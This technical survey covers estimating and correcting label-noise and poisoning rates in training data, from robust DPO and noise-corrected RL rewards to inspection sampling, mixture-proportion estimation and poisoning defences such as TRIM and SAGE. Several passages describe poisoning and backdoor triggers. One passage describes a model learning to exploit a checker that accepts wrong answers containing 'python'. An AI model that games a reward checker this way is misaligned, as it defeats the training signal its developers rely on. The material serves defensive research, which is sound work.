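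In direct preference optimization (DPO), the loss on a pair of answers is −log σ(m), where the margin m measures how much more the trained model favours the preferred answer than the original model did, and σ converts this margin into a probability. If every careful annotator would agree on a pair, a residual flip rate of 0.125 makes the loss lowest when the model gives the right answer a probability of 87.5%, so the model ends up underconfident. With a residual of −0.25, the loss is 1.25L₊ − 0.25L₋, where L₊ is the loss when the right answer is labelled as preferred and L₋ is the loss when the label is flipped. L₋ grows without limit as the model becomes surer of the right answer, so the total keeps falling however confident the model already is.

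Most real preferences are not unanimous. If a share P of careful annotators prefer one answer, then according to *ROPO* (2024), uncorrected DPO at a flip rate η will learn the probability P + (1−2P)η. Putting e in place of η gives the result of correcting at the wrong rate. For a true flip rate of 0.2, the learned probabilities are:

| True preference | No correction | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.3 |
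|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 57.5% | 60% | 65% |
| 80% | 68% | 72.5% | 80% | 95% |
| 90% | 74% | 80% | 90% | no limit |

Overestimating the flip rate distorts clear preferences before less clear ones. In the bottom right cell, the formula gives 110%, which no model can reach, so training pushes the probability towards 100% for as long as it runs.

The same effect appears in the gradient. In ordinary DPO, a pair has less influence as the model comes to agree with it. Chowdhury and colleagues show that their robust version adds a constant, c/(1−2c), to the weight of every pair, where c is the assumed rate. The constant is 0.125 at an assumed rate of 0.1, 0.75 at 0.3 and 2 at 0.4. For mislabelled pairs it pushes in the wrong direction, and the pushes cancel properly only if c is right. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and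 Osborne, 2025) adds that even when the model is almost certain that a label is wrong, the pair still has influence, and more than in ordinary DPO. The paper's own loss, which can also estimate the rate, reduces that influence to zero.

Conservative DPO, which adds the reversed loss, leaves a residual of ε + c − 2εc. This is larger than ε whenever c is positive and both c and ε are below one half. If the true rate ε is 0.2 and the user enters c = 0.1, the residual is 0.125 with the robust loss and 0.26 with the conservative one.

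### What the experiments on preferences show

Chowdhury and colleagues trained a model to write positive film reviews after reversing 40% of the preferences. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99, compared with 0.99 for a model trained on clean data. They knew the noise rate because they had set it themselves.

The share of corrupted labels in Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers was not known, so robust DPO was tested with assumed rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The lowest rate worked best. At 0.1, robust DPO improved a small model's win rate by 24.3% over its starting point, compared with 22.2% for ordinary DPO and 18.3% for conservative DPO. For a larger model, the improvements were 51.2%, 45.8% and 39.2%, respectively.

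This result is a little odd, because Fujisawa and colleagues cite reports that over 25% of the feedback in this dataset is inconsistent. If a quarter of the labels were random flips, assuming a rate of 0.1 would leave a residual of 0.19, while assuming 0.2 would leave only 0.08 and should do better. Much of the inconsistency may be honest disagreement over close pairs, which the model of random flips does not describe. Another possible explanation is that correction makes training noisier. Chowdhury and his co-authors derive a bound under which matching the accuracy of clean data at a flip rate of ε takes about 1/(1−2ε)² times as many pairs, which is 1.6 times as many at a rate of 0.1, 2.8 at 0.2 and 25 at 0.4. With a fixed amount of data, it may therefore be best to undercorrect on purpose.

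A better score also doesn't prove that the assumed rate is right. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) studies a case where the rate is known because the people collecting the preferences flip some of them at random to protect annotators' privacy. Robust DPO outperformed ordinary DPO, as expected, but it also did so when privacy wasn't needed and the experimenters flipped about 27% of the labels anyway. If adding noise and then correcting for it can beat leaving the labels alone, some of the benefit must come from something other than removing errors.

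Even a perfectly estimated average mislabeling rate can be wrong for nearly every pair. Suppose annotators mislabel 5% of easy pairs and 35% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, so the average is 20%. Using that average for every pair leaves a residual of −0.25 on the easy pairs, where the model becomes overconfident, and +0.25 on the hard ones, where it stays too uncertain.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) gives each pair its own flip probability. Its loss ignores a pair when this probability is 0.5 and can reverse the label when it is higher. But estimating so many probabilities is hard. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) calculates how accurately anyone could detect flipped labels with only one label per pair. If the true preference is 73% to 27%, and a label is as likely beforehand to be flipped as correct, even someone who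 knew both facts would misjudge 27% of the labels. For close pairs, no method can reliably tell a wrong label from an unusual opinion.

In classification, forward correction passes the model's predicted probabilities through a table of flip rates before comparing them with the recorded labels. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) shows that if the network has memorised its training labels, this amounts to replacing each recorded label with the true class most likely to be given that label. The replacement repairs some wrong labels but can spoil correct ones, even if the table is exact.

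A small error in the table of estimated rates can reverse the network's predictions. Suppose that 50% of dogs and 45% of cats carry the label "dog". With the correct rates, the network will predict "dog" for every image with that label. If the user overestimates the rate for cats as 52%, the network will predict "cat" for all of them, including the images that were labeled correctly.

### Correcting rewards from an unreliable checker

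Reinforcement learning can be more forgiving. Developers often train language models on mathematics or code by having a program, or another model, mark each answer right (1) or wrong (0). The checker accepts some wrong answers, at a rate ρ⁺, and rejects some right ones, at a rate ρ⁻. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, replace each reward r with

$$\frac{r - \hat\rho^+}{1 - \hat\rho^+ - \hat\rho^-}$$

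where the hats mark estimated rates. The training method then compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. Subtracting the same number from every reward does not affect this comparison, so only the denominator matters. If the estimates are wrong, the average update is multiplied by

$$\frac{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}{1 - \hat\rho^+ - \hat\rho^-}$$

For example, if both true rates are 0.2, assuming 0.1 for both makes the update 25% too small, and assuming 0.3 makes it 50% too large. Overestimating the rates is again the worse mistake, but the update still points in the right direction on average. Some versions of the training method also divide by the standard deviation within the group. This cancels the simple correction, so a wrong rate makes no difference unless the user also adjusts the standard deviation.

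The size of the update matters because developers usually add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. If the assumed error rates are too high, the reward is weighted too heavily relative to this penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues did not train with deliberately wrong rates, but one of their results suggests that a larger update can itself be useful. With known error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the correction raised a small Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics from 59.8% to 71.0%, while the same model reached only 65.7% with perfect rewards. They suggest that the correction also acts as regularization. However, the correction only enlarges the reward in this setting, so a penalty that was too strong before the correction would also explain the result.

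Overestimating the error rates becomes dangerous when the checker is poor. One reward model for code accepted 53% of wrong answers and rejected 23% of right ones, so the denominator, one minus the sum of the two rates, was 0.237. If a user overestimated that sum by more than 0.237, the denominator would turn negative and training would favour wrong answers. For mathematics, the paper estimated the rates from 747 right and 747 wrong answers. Its guarantee for a sample of that size allows the sum to be off by 0.108, which would be 46% of the code checker's denominator.

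*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checker errors, which show how much harm can come from assuming that the checker is perfect. Random errors mostly slow learning down. In one study, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after the experimenters reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. A Llama model in the same study collapsed when 30% were reversed. The kind of error matters as well as the total. In a code-writing task where the rates of wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted answers added up to 0.7, the final score was 16.0 when most of the errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 for a run without errors.

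Errors that the model can learn to trigger are far worse. In a controlled arithmetic task, a checker that accepted wrong answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. Measuring the checker's error rate before training would give little warning of this, because that rate depends on how often the untrained model uses the word. Gupta and Joshi also describe a checker that caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from stronger ones. Nobody has yet directly measured whether a checker catches fewer wrong answers as a model improves during training, but if it does, an estimate that was correct at the start will be much too low by the end.

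### Which way to err

Someone who trims data should generally assume a corrupted share a little above their best estimate, and someone who uses a noise-corrected loss should assume one a little below it.

| Method | Harm if the assumed rate is too low | Harm if the assumed rate is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Trimming | Corrupt records stay in and bias the model | Valid extremes, small groups and hard examples disappear, and the data look less varied than they are |
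| Outlier filter with a variance threshold | The filter keeps cutting into clean data | The filter stops early and leaves corrupt records in |
| Anomaly detector that flags a set share | Anomalies go unnoticed | Normal records set off false alarms |
| Noise-corrected loss, including robust DPO | Some label noise remains and the model is underconfident | The loss rewards overconfidence, and above 2ε/(1+2ε) the residual is larger than with no correction |
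| Corrected rewards in reinforcement learning | Updates are too small | Updates are too large, and they reverse if the assumed error rates add up to more than 1 |

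## Using inspected examples or a trusted sample

The most direct way to estimate the contamination rate is to inspect a random sample of the training set. If 6 out of 300 records are bad, the estimated rate is 2%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%. If none are bad, the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 1%. Inspection can give an upper limit, which the data alone cannot, because the inspector knows things about the records that can't be learned from their distribution. The precision depends on the number of records inspected and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. Inspecting four times as many records roughly halves the width of the interval, so 24 bad records in 1,200 give an interval of 1.3% to 3.0%.

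Random inspection works badly when corruption is rare, and a few hundred poisoned items may be enough to attack even a huge dataset. If 250 out of 10 million items are poisoned, someone would have to inspect about 120,000 random items for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they found exactly one, the estimated total would range from 2 to about 460.

### When the inspector makes mistakes

These figures assume that the inspector recognises every corrupt record and never flags a clean one. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested that assumption with 48 professional data labellers and 16 kinds of attack, using sets of 1,000 small photographs of which 100 were poisoned. The labellers missed about 8% of the poisoned images when the attacker had only flipped the label, but more than 86% when the attacker had altered the image slightly and left the label correct. They also flagged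 9% of the clean images.

At low contamination rates, the false alarms do more damage than the misses. Let r be the share of corrupt records that the inspector catches and f the share of clean records that they flag by mistake. The inspector then flags a share εr + (1−ε)f of all records, so

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\text{share flagged} - f}{r - f}$$

For flipped labels, r is about 0.92 and f about 0.09. At a true rate of 2%, the inspector would flag about 32 of 300 records, an apparent rate of 11%. The formula removes this bias, but the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for a perfect inspector. For altered images, r is at most 0.14, so close to f that the standard error would be about 34 points and the estimate too imprecise to be useful. The user also has to know r and f, and can measure them by planting bad examples among the good ones, but only for the kinds of corruption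 they think of.

An automatic detector can make each inspection count for more, even if its scores are unreliable. Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples*, give every record j a score sⱼ between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be clean, then inspect a random subset L of m records out of N. With Iⱼ = 1 for a record that turns out to be clean and 0 for a corrupt one, their estimate of the number of clean records is

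$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j + \frac{N}{m}\sum_{j \in L}(I_j - s_j)$$

Suppose a detector's scores for 10,000 records add up to 9,500, which is its estimate of the number of clean records. An inspector checks 300 of the records and finds 294 clean, but the detector's scores for those 300 add up to 286. The detector has therefore undercounted clean records by 8 in 300, or about 267 in 10,000. Adding 267 to 9,500 gives a corrected count of 9,767 clean records and an estimated contamination rate of about 2.3%.

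Gligić and Farahi prove that this count is right on average however bad the scores are, because the random inspection measures the detector's error. They use the count to calculate the distance between the clean part of a dataset and a reference sample. Bad scores do make the estimate less precise. At a true rate of 2%, 300 inspections alone give a standard error of 0.8 points. Adding a yes-or-no detector that is wrong about 0.5% of records halves that, but one that is wrong about 10% of them more than doubles it. A small pilot inspection can show which case applies. The proof assumes that the inspector makes no mistakes.

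### Comparing the training set with a trusted sample

Users who have a trusted sample can estimate the contamination rate without inspecting any other examples. A trusted sample is a small set of examples that they know or assume to be clean, such as records from one contributor whose work they have checked. Most of the methods come from positive-unlabelled learning, with the trusted sample as the "positive" examples and the suspect training set as the "unlabelled" ones.

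The user trains a classifier to distinguish the trusted sample from the training set, with higher scores for examples that look more like the trusted sample, and then compares the share of each set that scores above some threshold. Suppose 40% of the trusted sample and 34% of the training set score above it. By the same reasoning as for the dose bands, at most 0.34/0.40 = 85% of the training set is clean, so at least 15% is corrupt. Because the classifier chooses the region to compare, the method can be used on images and text.

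Write F(c), H(c) and Q(c) for the shares of the training set, the clean data and the corrupt data that score at least c. Then

$$\frac{F(c)}{H(c)} = (1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\frac{Q(c)}{H(c)}$$

The ratio is never below the true clean share, and it equals the clean share if no corrupt record scores above c. A high threshold lets in less corruption but leaves fewer records to count. Best Bin Estimation, a method that Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, handles this trade-off by adding a penalty for small counts. It picks the threshold that minimises

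$$\frac{\hat F(c)}{\hat H(c)} + \frac{1+\gamma}{\hat H(c)}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n_F}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n_H}}\right)$$

and reports the plain ratio at that threshold as the clean share. The hats mark shares counted in held-out examples that the classifier did not train on, n_F and n_H are the numbers of those examples, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and γ is a small constant, 0.01 in the experiments. The table works through four thresholds with δ = 0.1.

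| Trusted sample above threshold | Training set above threshold | Ratio | Ratio plus penalty, 2,000 examples of each | Ratio plus penalty, 20,000 examples of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| 80% | 72% | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 40% | 34% | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 4% | 0.80 | 2.03 | 1.19 |

With 20,000 examples of each kind, the method chooses the 40% bin and estimates a contamination rate of 15%. With 2,000, it chooses the safer 80% bin and estimates 10%. Small samples therefore tend to lower the estimated rate. Without the penalty, the method would choose the 5% bin, where the low ratio may be due to chance. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses Best Bin Estimation but omits the penalty from its summary of the formula, so anyone implementing the method from that summary would need to add it back.

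Garg and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, the estimate is within

$$\frac{\text{constant}}{H(c^*)}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{n_F}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{n_H}}\right)$$

of the lowest ratio that any threshold could give with unlimited data, where c* is the threshold that gives it. If some threshold has clean records above it and no corrupt ones, that lowest ratio is the true clean share, and four times as much data halves the bound. This "pure bin" condition is irreducibility applied to the classifier's scores. If no bin is pure, the estimated rate settles below the true one.

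The guarantee describes how the error shrinks, but it is too loose to serve as a margin of error. With 2,000 examples of each kind and a 40% bin, the constants in the proof allow the estimate of the clean share to be up to 61 percentage points too high. A user can get a tighter margin by choosing the threshold on some of the held-out data and computing the ratio on the rest. With 2,000 fresh examples of each kind, a ratio of 0.85 gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 91% on the clean share, which puts the corrupt share at about 9% or more.

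Inspection can correct the estimate when a bin is impure, as the expert's judgement of low-dose records did for the dose bands. If inspection shows that 95% of the training records above the threshold are clean, the clean share of the whole set is 0.95 × 0.85, or about 81%. The method of Zhu and colleagues extends this idea to any existing estimator. The user keeps each suspect record with a probability at least as high as its chance of being clean, runs the estimator on the remaining records, and multiplies the result by the share of records kept. In the dose-band example, the expert judged 84% of the low-dose records to be clean, so the user keeps 420 of the 500 low-dose records and all 500 others. The low-dose share falls to 420/920, which is 0.761 times the low-dose share in the clean distribution. Multiplying 0.761 by 0.92, the share of records kept, again gives a clean share of 70%.

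### Alternating between the estimate and the classifier

The classifier in this method learns from misleading labels. Its task is to separate trusted examples from suspect ones, but most of the suspect ones may be clean, and a large neural network will eventually memorise them as suspect. The iterative scheme of Garg and colleagues, (TED)ⁿ, short for "Transform-Estimate-Discard", tries to remove those examples as it goes:

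1. Split both the trusted sample and the suspect training set into a part for training and a held-out part.
2. Train the classifier for a while to tell trusted examples from suspect ones. The experiments used 100 passes through the data.
3. Estimate the clean share with Best Bin Estimation on the held-out part.
4. Rank the suspect training examples by how clean they look to the classifier, and set aside the top ones, up to the estimated clean share.
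5. Train for one pass on the trusted examples against the suspect ones that remain, treating those as corrupt.
6. Go back to step 3, and stop when the training error settles.

If 7,000 of 10,000 suspect examples are clean and the current estimate is 75%, the scheme sets aside 7,500. With a perfect ranking, the remaining 2,500 are all corrupt, and the classifier can learn to recognize corruption instead of the suspect dataset. That should push corrupt examples out of the top bin, which improves the next estimate.

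Garg and colleagues tested the scheme on equal mixtures of two classes of images or text, using a sample of one class as the trusted set. The table gives the average error in the estimated share, in percentage points.

| Data | Network | Best Bin Estimation alone | (TED)ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, five classes against five | ResNet | 9.1 | 2.6 |
| Same | All-convolutional | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Same | Fully connected | 17.7 | 22.5 |
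| Cats and dogs | ResNet | 17.6 | 7.8 |
| Same | All-convolutional | 12.8 | 6.6 |
| Handwritten digits, 0–4 against 5–9 | Fully connected | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | Fully connected | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Film reviews, positive and negative | BERT | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Alternating helped in six of the eight cases, even though Best Bin Estimation alone was stopped when its classifier was most accurate on the true labels, an advantage no real user would have. The choice of network mattered at least as much as the choice of method. On the first set of photographs, the error of (TED)ⁿ ranged from 2.6 to 22.5 points depending on the network, and a user without true labels would have trouble telling how large their error was. The classifier lost little accuracy from having to estimate the share. With a ResNet on those photographs, it reached 82.7%, against 82.3% for a similar procedure that knew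 the true share.

The evidence is much weaker for nearly clean datasets, which are what most users care about. All the results above are for a mixture that is half "corrupt", and the corrupt examples are a different class of object rather than subtly altered examples. Garg and colleagues also varied the share, but they left out high clean shares for the photographs and film reviews because every method gave trivial estimates at those shares. Even an error of 2.6 percentage points would be larger than a true corruption rate of 2%.

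### What can go wrong in the loop

Garg and colleagues' convergence result covers only a simpler procedure, in which the user supplies the true clean share and it stays fixed. Neither setting aside the highest-loss examples nor refitting the classifier to the rest can raise the total loss on the examples kept. With unlimited data and a perfect refit, the loss therefore never rises from one round to the next, though it may level off at a poor solution. The argument doesn't carry over to (TED)ⁿ, because each new estimate changes the number of examples in the loss. If the estimated clean share rises from 70% to 80%, some of the examples set aside return to training, and the loss can rise.

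The loop mostly errs by overestimating the clean share. The ratio F(c)/H(c) can't fall below the true clean share for any classifier, so a bad classifier makes the estimate too high unless sampling noise outweighs the bias. The scheme then sets aside too many examples, starting with the corrupt ones that look cleanest. Because the classifier isn't trained on those, they are likely to keep scoring high and to keep the next estimate high. In the extreme case the estimate is close to 100% and the scheme sets aside everything, leaving no corrupt examples to learn from. Early estimates are often that high, which is why training starts with step 2. When Garg and colleagues skipped that step, the results were often just as good, but on cats and dogs one network learned nothing.

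If noise makes the estimated clean share too low, clean examples stay in training with the label "corrupt". A large network can memorise these examples, which is the problem the scheme was meant to solve, but later rounds may correct the estimate using the held-out data.

### Estimators since 2021

Nobody has settled which estimator is best. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that assumes the user knows the share or gets it from an existing estimator, such as Best Bin Estimation. It does not compare estimators. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) describes an older remedy for overestimates of the clean share, which rules out any share that would require more clean data in some region than the dataset contains there. This remedy cannot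 help when irreducibility fails.

Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*, assume that two features of the corrupt records are statistically independent, instead of assuming irreducibility. Suppose 50% of clean records have feature A, 50% have feature B and 40% have both. Among corrupt records, 20% have A, 20% have B and 4% have both, as independence implies. If 70% of the training set is clean, then 41% of it has A, 41% has B and 29.2% has both. The user subtracts a trial share of clean data from these figures and checks whether A and B are independent in what is left. Subtracting 60% leaves records of which 27.5% have each feature and 13% have both, though independence would give 7.6%. Subtracting 70% leaves records of which 20% have each feature and 4% have both, which matches independence,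 so the clean share is 70%.

In four experiments that satisfied this assumption but deliberately violated irreducibility, the average error was between 1.3 and 5.3 percentage points. Three older estimators had larger errors in every experiment, but the comparison did not include Best Bin Estimation or (TED)ⁿ. Hirose and colleagues also provide a test of independence that needs no labels, whereas nobody can check irreducibility. In simulations with 2,000 examples in each set, the test detected a moderate violation 99% of the time. However, they used true labels to find suitable pairs of features in real data. An attacker who knows about the method could make the features of the poisoned examples depend on each other.

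### When the trusted sample comes from somewhere else

All of these estimators assume that the clean part of the training set follows the same distribution as the trusted sample. If it doesn't, they count the difference as corruption. In the dose-band example, the shortage of low doses implied a contamination rate of at least 16.7%. If the clean figures came from one clinic and the pooled data from another whose patients need higher doses, the true rate could be zero. A classifier makes the problem worse because it uses any detectable difference between the sources, such as date format or image resolution. If it can separate them perfectly, the estimated contamination rate will be 100%.

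A mismatch like this can make the ratio overstate contamination, which otherwise happens only through sampling noise. The surest way to avoid the mismatch is to draw the trusted sample from the training set itself, by inspecting records at random and keeping the clean ones. But removing those clean records from the training set raises the corruption rate among the rest. If 900 of 1,000 records are clean and the user takes out 300 of the clean ones, 100 of the remaining 700 are corrupt, or 14.3% instead of 10%. Wang and colleagues show that if the original clean share is π and the user takes out a fraction c of the clean records, the clean share of the rest is (1−c)π/(1−cπ). They found that overlooking this shift significantly worsened the performance of many of the learning algorithms they tested.

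### When the trusted sample is poisoned

A few corrupt examples in the trusted sample do limited damage to an estimate of the rate. If a share ρ of the trusted sample is corrupt in the same way as the training set, the best ratio becomes (1−ε)/(1−ρ), and the estimated rate is

$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{\varepsilon - \rho}{1 - \rho}$$

If 1% of the trusted sample is corrupt, the estimate would be 9.1% for a true rate of 10%, and 1.0% for a true rate of 2%. If the trusted sample is an unchecked random draw from the training set, both have the same corruption rate and the estimate is zero. The method of Hirose and colleagues can in principle estimate both rates at once, if the clean records also have suitable independent features. But its errors grow as the two rates get closer, and the rates will usually be close if both sets are mostly clean.

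Defences that use the trusted sample to find individual poisoned examples, or to remove their effect from a model, are far more fragile. Zeng and colleagues added poisoned examples to the trusted sets of five such defences.

| Defence | Poisoned examples in trusted set | Measure | Clean trusted set | Poisoned trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 1 of 100 | Poisoned images found | 99.95% | 3.11% |
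| MNTD, which detects poisoned models | 10 of 1,000 | Detection score (50% is chance) | 99.92% | 62.78% |
| I-BAU, which repairs poisoned models | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success rate | 12.58% | 81.82% |
| Neural Cleanse, which also repairs them | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success rate | 18.83% | 62.67% |
| MW-Net, which reweights mislabelled data | 20 of 100 | Model accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% |

The attack success rate is how often the trained model does what the attacker wanted on the inputs the attacker chose. The paper's results varied across the five defences. Three collapsed at about 1% poison, Neural Cleanse was tested at 3%, and MW-Net lost about 9 points of accuracy with a fifth of its trusted set mislabelled, but still did better than no defence. The abstract describes a dramatic decline with less than 1% poison, and later work has repeated this as a finding about all five defences.

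Inspected samples can easily include poisoned examples. Suppose 1% of a dataset consists of slightly altered images with correct labels, and the inspectors are as good as those in the study. A set of 100 images that passed inspection then has about a 61% chance of containing at least one poisoned image, and a set of 1,000 almost certainly contains at least one.

Zeng and colleagues propose picking a clean subset automatically. Their method searches for a split of the data where a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other, since clean and poisoned examples should predict each other poorly. In their experiments, the chosen subset was completely clean under a wide range of attacks. The method may suit the defences in the table, but it's risky for estimating the corruption rate. A subset selected for looking clean probably contains too many typical examples, so rarer clean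 examples in the training set would count as corruption.

### Using verified poisons as well

A user who inspects data carefully enough to find clean examples may find some poisoned ones too. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use both kinds. Their method first trains a neural network on a separate set of images to place similar images close together. It then gives every image i in the suspect dataset the score

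$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_{j} e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}\, g_j}{\sum_{j} e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}}$$

where j runs over the verified images, gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned one and 0 for a clean one, sim measures similarity, and τ controls how strongly the closest images dominate. The method removes every image that scores 0.5 or more. It fits nothing to the verified images, so it cannot overfit them however few there are.

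Han and colleagues tested the method on 50,000 photographs, of which 500, or 1%, were poisoned to make a model misclassify one particular image. Given 20 verified clean images, two from each class, and 2 verified poisons, it found at least 480 of the 500 on average. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time, whereas the two strongest had succeeded in 75% to 100% of trials without a defence. The method was less effective against four attacks that plant a hidden trigger, lowering their success rates from 90–94% to 13–46%.

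Finding even two verified poisons can require inspecting many images. At a contamination rate of 1%, a perfect inspector would have to look at about 470 random images for a 95% chance of finding two. An inspector who catches 14% of altered images would need to look at about 3,400. The clean examples also have to cover every class. When the experimenters drew them at random instead, the method removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images rather than a few hundred.

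The method still depends on correct verification, and Han and colleagues did not test what happens when a poison is mistakenly labeled clean. The formula suggests that the method can tolerate some of these mistakes. If two poisons are verified and a third is labeled clean, and all three are equally similar to a suspect image, the score would be at most two thirds, which is still high enough for removal. With two labeled clean, it would be at most one half. Han and colleagues also point out that an attacker could make the poisons differ from one another, so that the verified ones no longer resemble the rest.

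The share of images that the method removes is not an estimate of the contamination rate. When 1% of the photographs were poisoned, it removed 1.5% to 2.0% of all the photographs, and 35% to 51% of those removed were clean. On a second dataset of 100,000 images, where 0.25% were poisoned, it removed 0.19% and found only about half of the poisoned images. To estimate the rate, the user would have to inspect random samples of both the removed and the remaining images. A small sample of the removed images is enough, because there are few of them and a large share are poisoned. The number of poisoned images among the rest is harder to estimate. If the method removed 850 of the 50,000 photographs and an inspector found no poison in a random sample of 300 of the others, there could still be about 490 poisoned images among them.

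## Trying a range of rates and refitting at each

Someone with no trusted sample and no time to inspect records can still estimate the corruption rate by trying a range of rates, fitting a model as if each were correct, and comparing how well the models fit. This method has a sound basis when random errors flip the labels, but a much weaker one when an attacker chooses the bad records.

### Guessing the flip rate of labels

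Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, study a learner that must pick a rule for sorting examples into two classes. Each recorded label has the same chance ε, below one half, of being wrong. A rule that misclassifies a share d of the examples then disagrees with the recorded labels at a rate of

$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,d$$

At a flip rate of 30%, a perfect rule disagrees with 30% of the labels and a rule that is wrong on 10% of examples disagrees with 34%. The better rule always has fewer disagreements, so the learner can choose the rule with the fewest without knowing ε.

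The number of examples needed depends on the flip rate. Telling those two rules apart means detecting a difference of 4 percentage points at a flip rate of 30%, but only 1 point at 45%, which takes roughly 16 times as many examples. Theorists therefore usually give the learner an upper bound on the rate. The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* does this for simplicity and notes that the assumption can be removed.

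Angluin and Laird show that it is enough to know that the rate is below one half. The learner guesses a bound and tests it:

1. Assume that the flip rate is at most 1/4, and draw enough examples for that bound.
2. Find the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.
3. If its disagreement rate is comfortably below the bound, stop.
4. Otherwise raise the bound, draw a larger sample and go back to step 2.

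A natural schedule moves the upper bound half of the remaining distance to 1/2 at each step, giving 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on. Each step needs about four times as many examples as the one before. If the true rate is 30%, the test at 25% fails because even the best rule disagrees with about 30% of the labels. The test at 37.5% succeeds, which gives the learner a valid upper bound of 37.5% and an estimate of about 30%.

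The data can provide an upper bound on the corruption rate here because the flips are random and one of the candidate rules is assumed to be exactly right, so every disagreement with that rule is a flipped label. When the corruption is arbitrary, data alone cannot provide such a bound. If the best available rule is wrong on 5% of examples and the true flip rate is 20%, the estimate will be 23%. If the family of rules is rich enough to memorise the labels, its best rule will disagree with none of them and the estimate will be zero, so the sample must be large relative to the number of rules. Angluin and Laird also show that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is computationally intractable in general, though feasible for some families.

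### Where TRIM stops

An attacker who poisons regression data can choose which records to corrupt and how, so counting disagreements no longer works. Methods that search over rates in this case build on TRIM, an algorithm that Jagielski and colleagues designed for a known number p of poisoned points. TRIM alternates between fitting a model to N − p of the N points and picking the N − p points with the smallest residuals.

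Each round reconsiders every point, so a clean record left out of the first random draw can return, and a poisoned one that was included can be dropped. Choosing the N − p points with the smallest residuals minimizes the loss for the current model, and refitting minimizes it for the chosen points, so neither step can raise the loss. Since there are only finitely many ways to choose the points, the loss must eventually stop falling. The number of possible choices is enormous, but Jagielski and colleagues never saw the algorithm take more than a few dozen rounds. It took 0.02 seconds on average on their house-price data. Given the correct p, it kept the error of two kinds of linear model within 1% of their error on unpoisoned data, or below it.

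TRIM's loop can stop at the wrong subset. Suppose the data are the five values 0, 0, 0, 4 and 5, the last two are poisoned, and the model is a single number, the mean. TRIM is set to leave out two values. If it starts with 0, 4 and 5, the mean is 3. The residuals of 4 and 5 are 1 and 2, and those of the three zeros are all 3, so TRIM keeps 4, 5 and one zero again and stops. The mean squared residual is 4.67, but it would be zero if TRIM kept the three zeros. Of the ten possible starting sets, three lead to this wrong answer and seven lead to the right one. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that TRIM finds only a local minimum. Several random starts would help, since the user can keep the result with the lowest loss.

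### Letting the training loss choose the rate

The iTrim defence, from Müller and colleagues, runs TRIM at several assumed rates. The user supplies a maximum rate ε_max, a number of runs r and a threshold t. The algorithm is:

1. Space r candidate rates evenly from 0 to ε_max, so that neighbouring candidates are ε_max/(r−1) apart.
2. Run TRIM at each candidate rate and record the training loss L on the points it keeps.
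3. Choose the lowest candidate whose loss differs from that of the previous candidate by less than t.
4. Run TRIM at the chosen rate and return the points it keeps.

Müller and colleagues look at how fast the training loss falls as the assumed rate increases. They cannot simply choose the rate with the lowest loss, because discarding more points nearly always reduces it. As long as poisoned points remain, each increase in the assumed rate removes some very large residuals and the loss drops steeply. Once the poisoned points are gone, TRIM can remove only ordinary points and the loss levels off. The curve of loss against assumed rate therefore resembles two straight lines that meet in a kink at the true rate.

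Suppose there are 1,000 clean points with a mean squared residual of 0.003 and 40 poisoned points with a squared residual of 0.5 each. For simplicity, assume the clean residuals follow a bell curve and ignore the effect of refitting. The rate is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean points, as in the iTrim formula, so the correct rate is 4%.

| Assumed rate | Points removed | Poisoned points left | Training loss | Fall from previous rate |
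|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 40 | 0.0221 | – |
| 2% | 20 | 20 | 0.0127 | 0.0094 |
| 4% | 40 | 0 | 0.0030 | 0.0097 |
| 6% | 59 | 0 | 0.0026 | 0.0004 |

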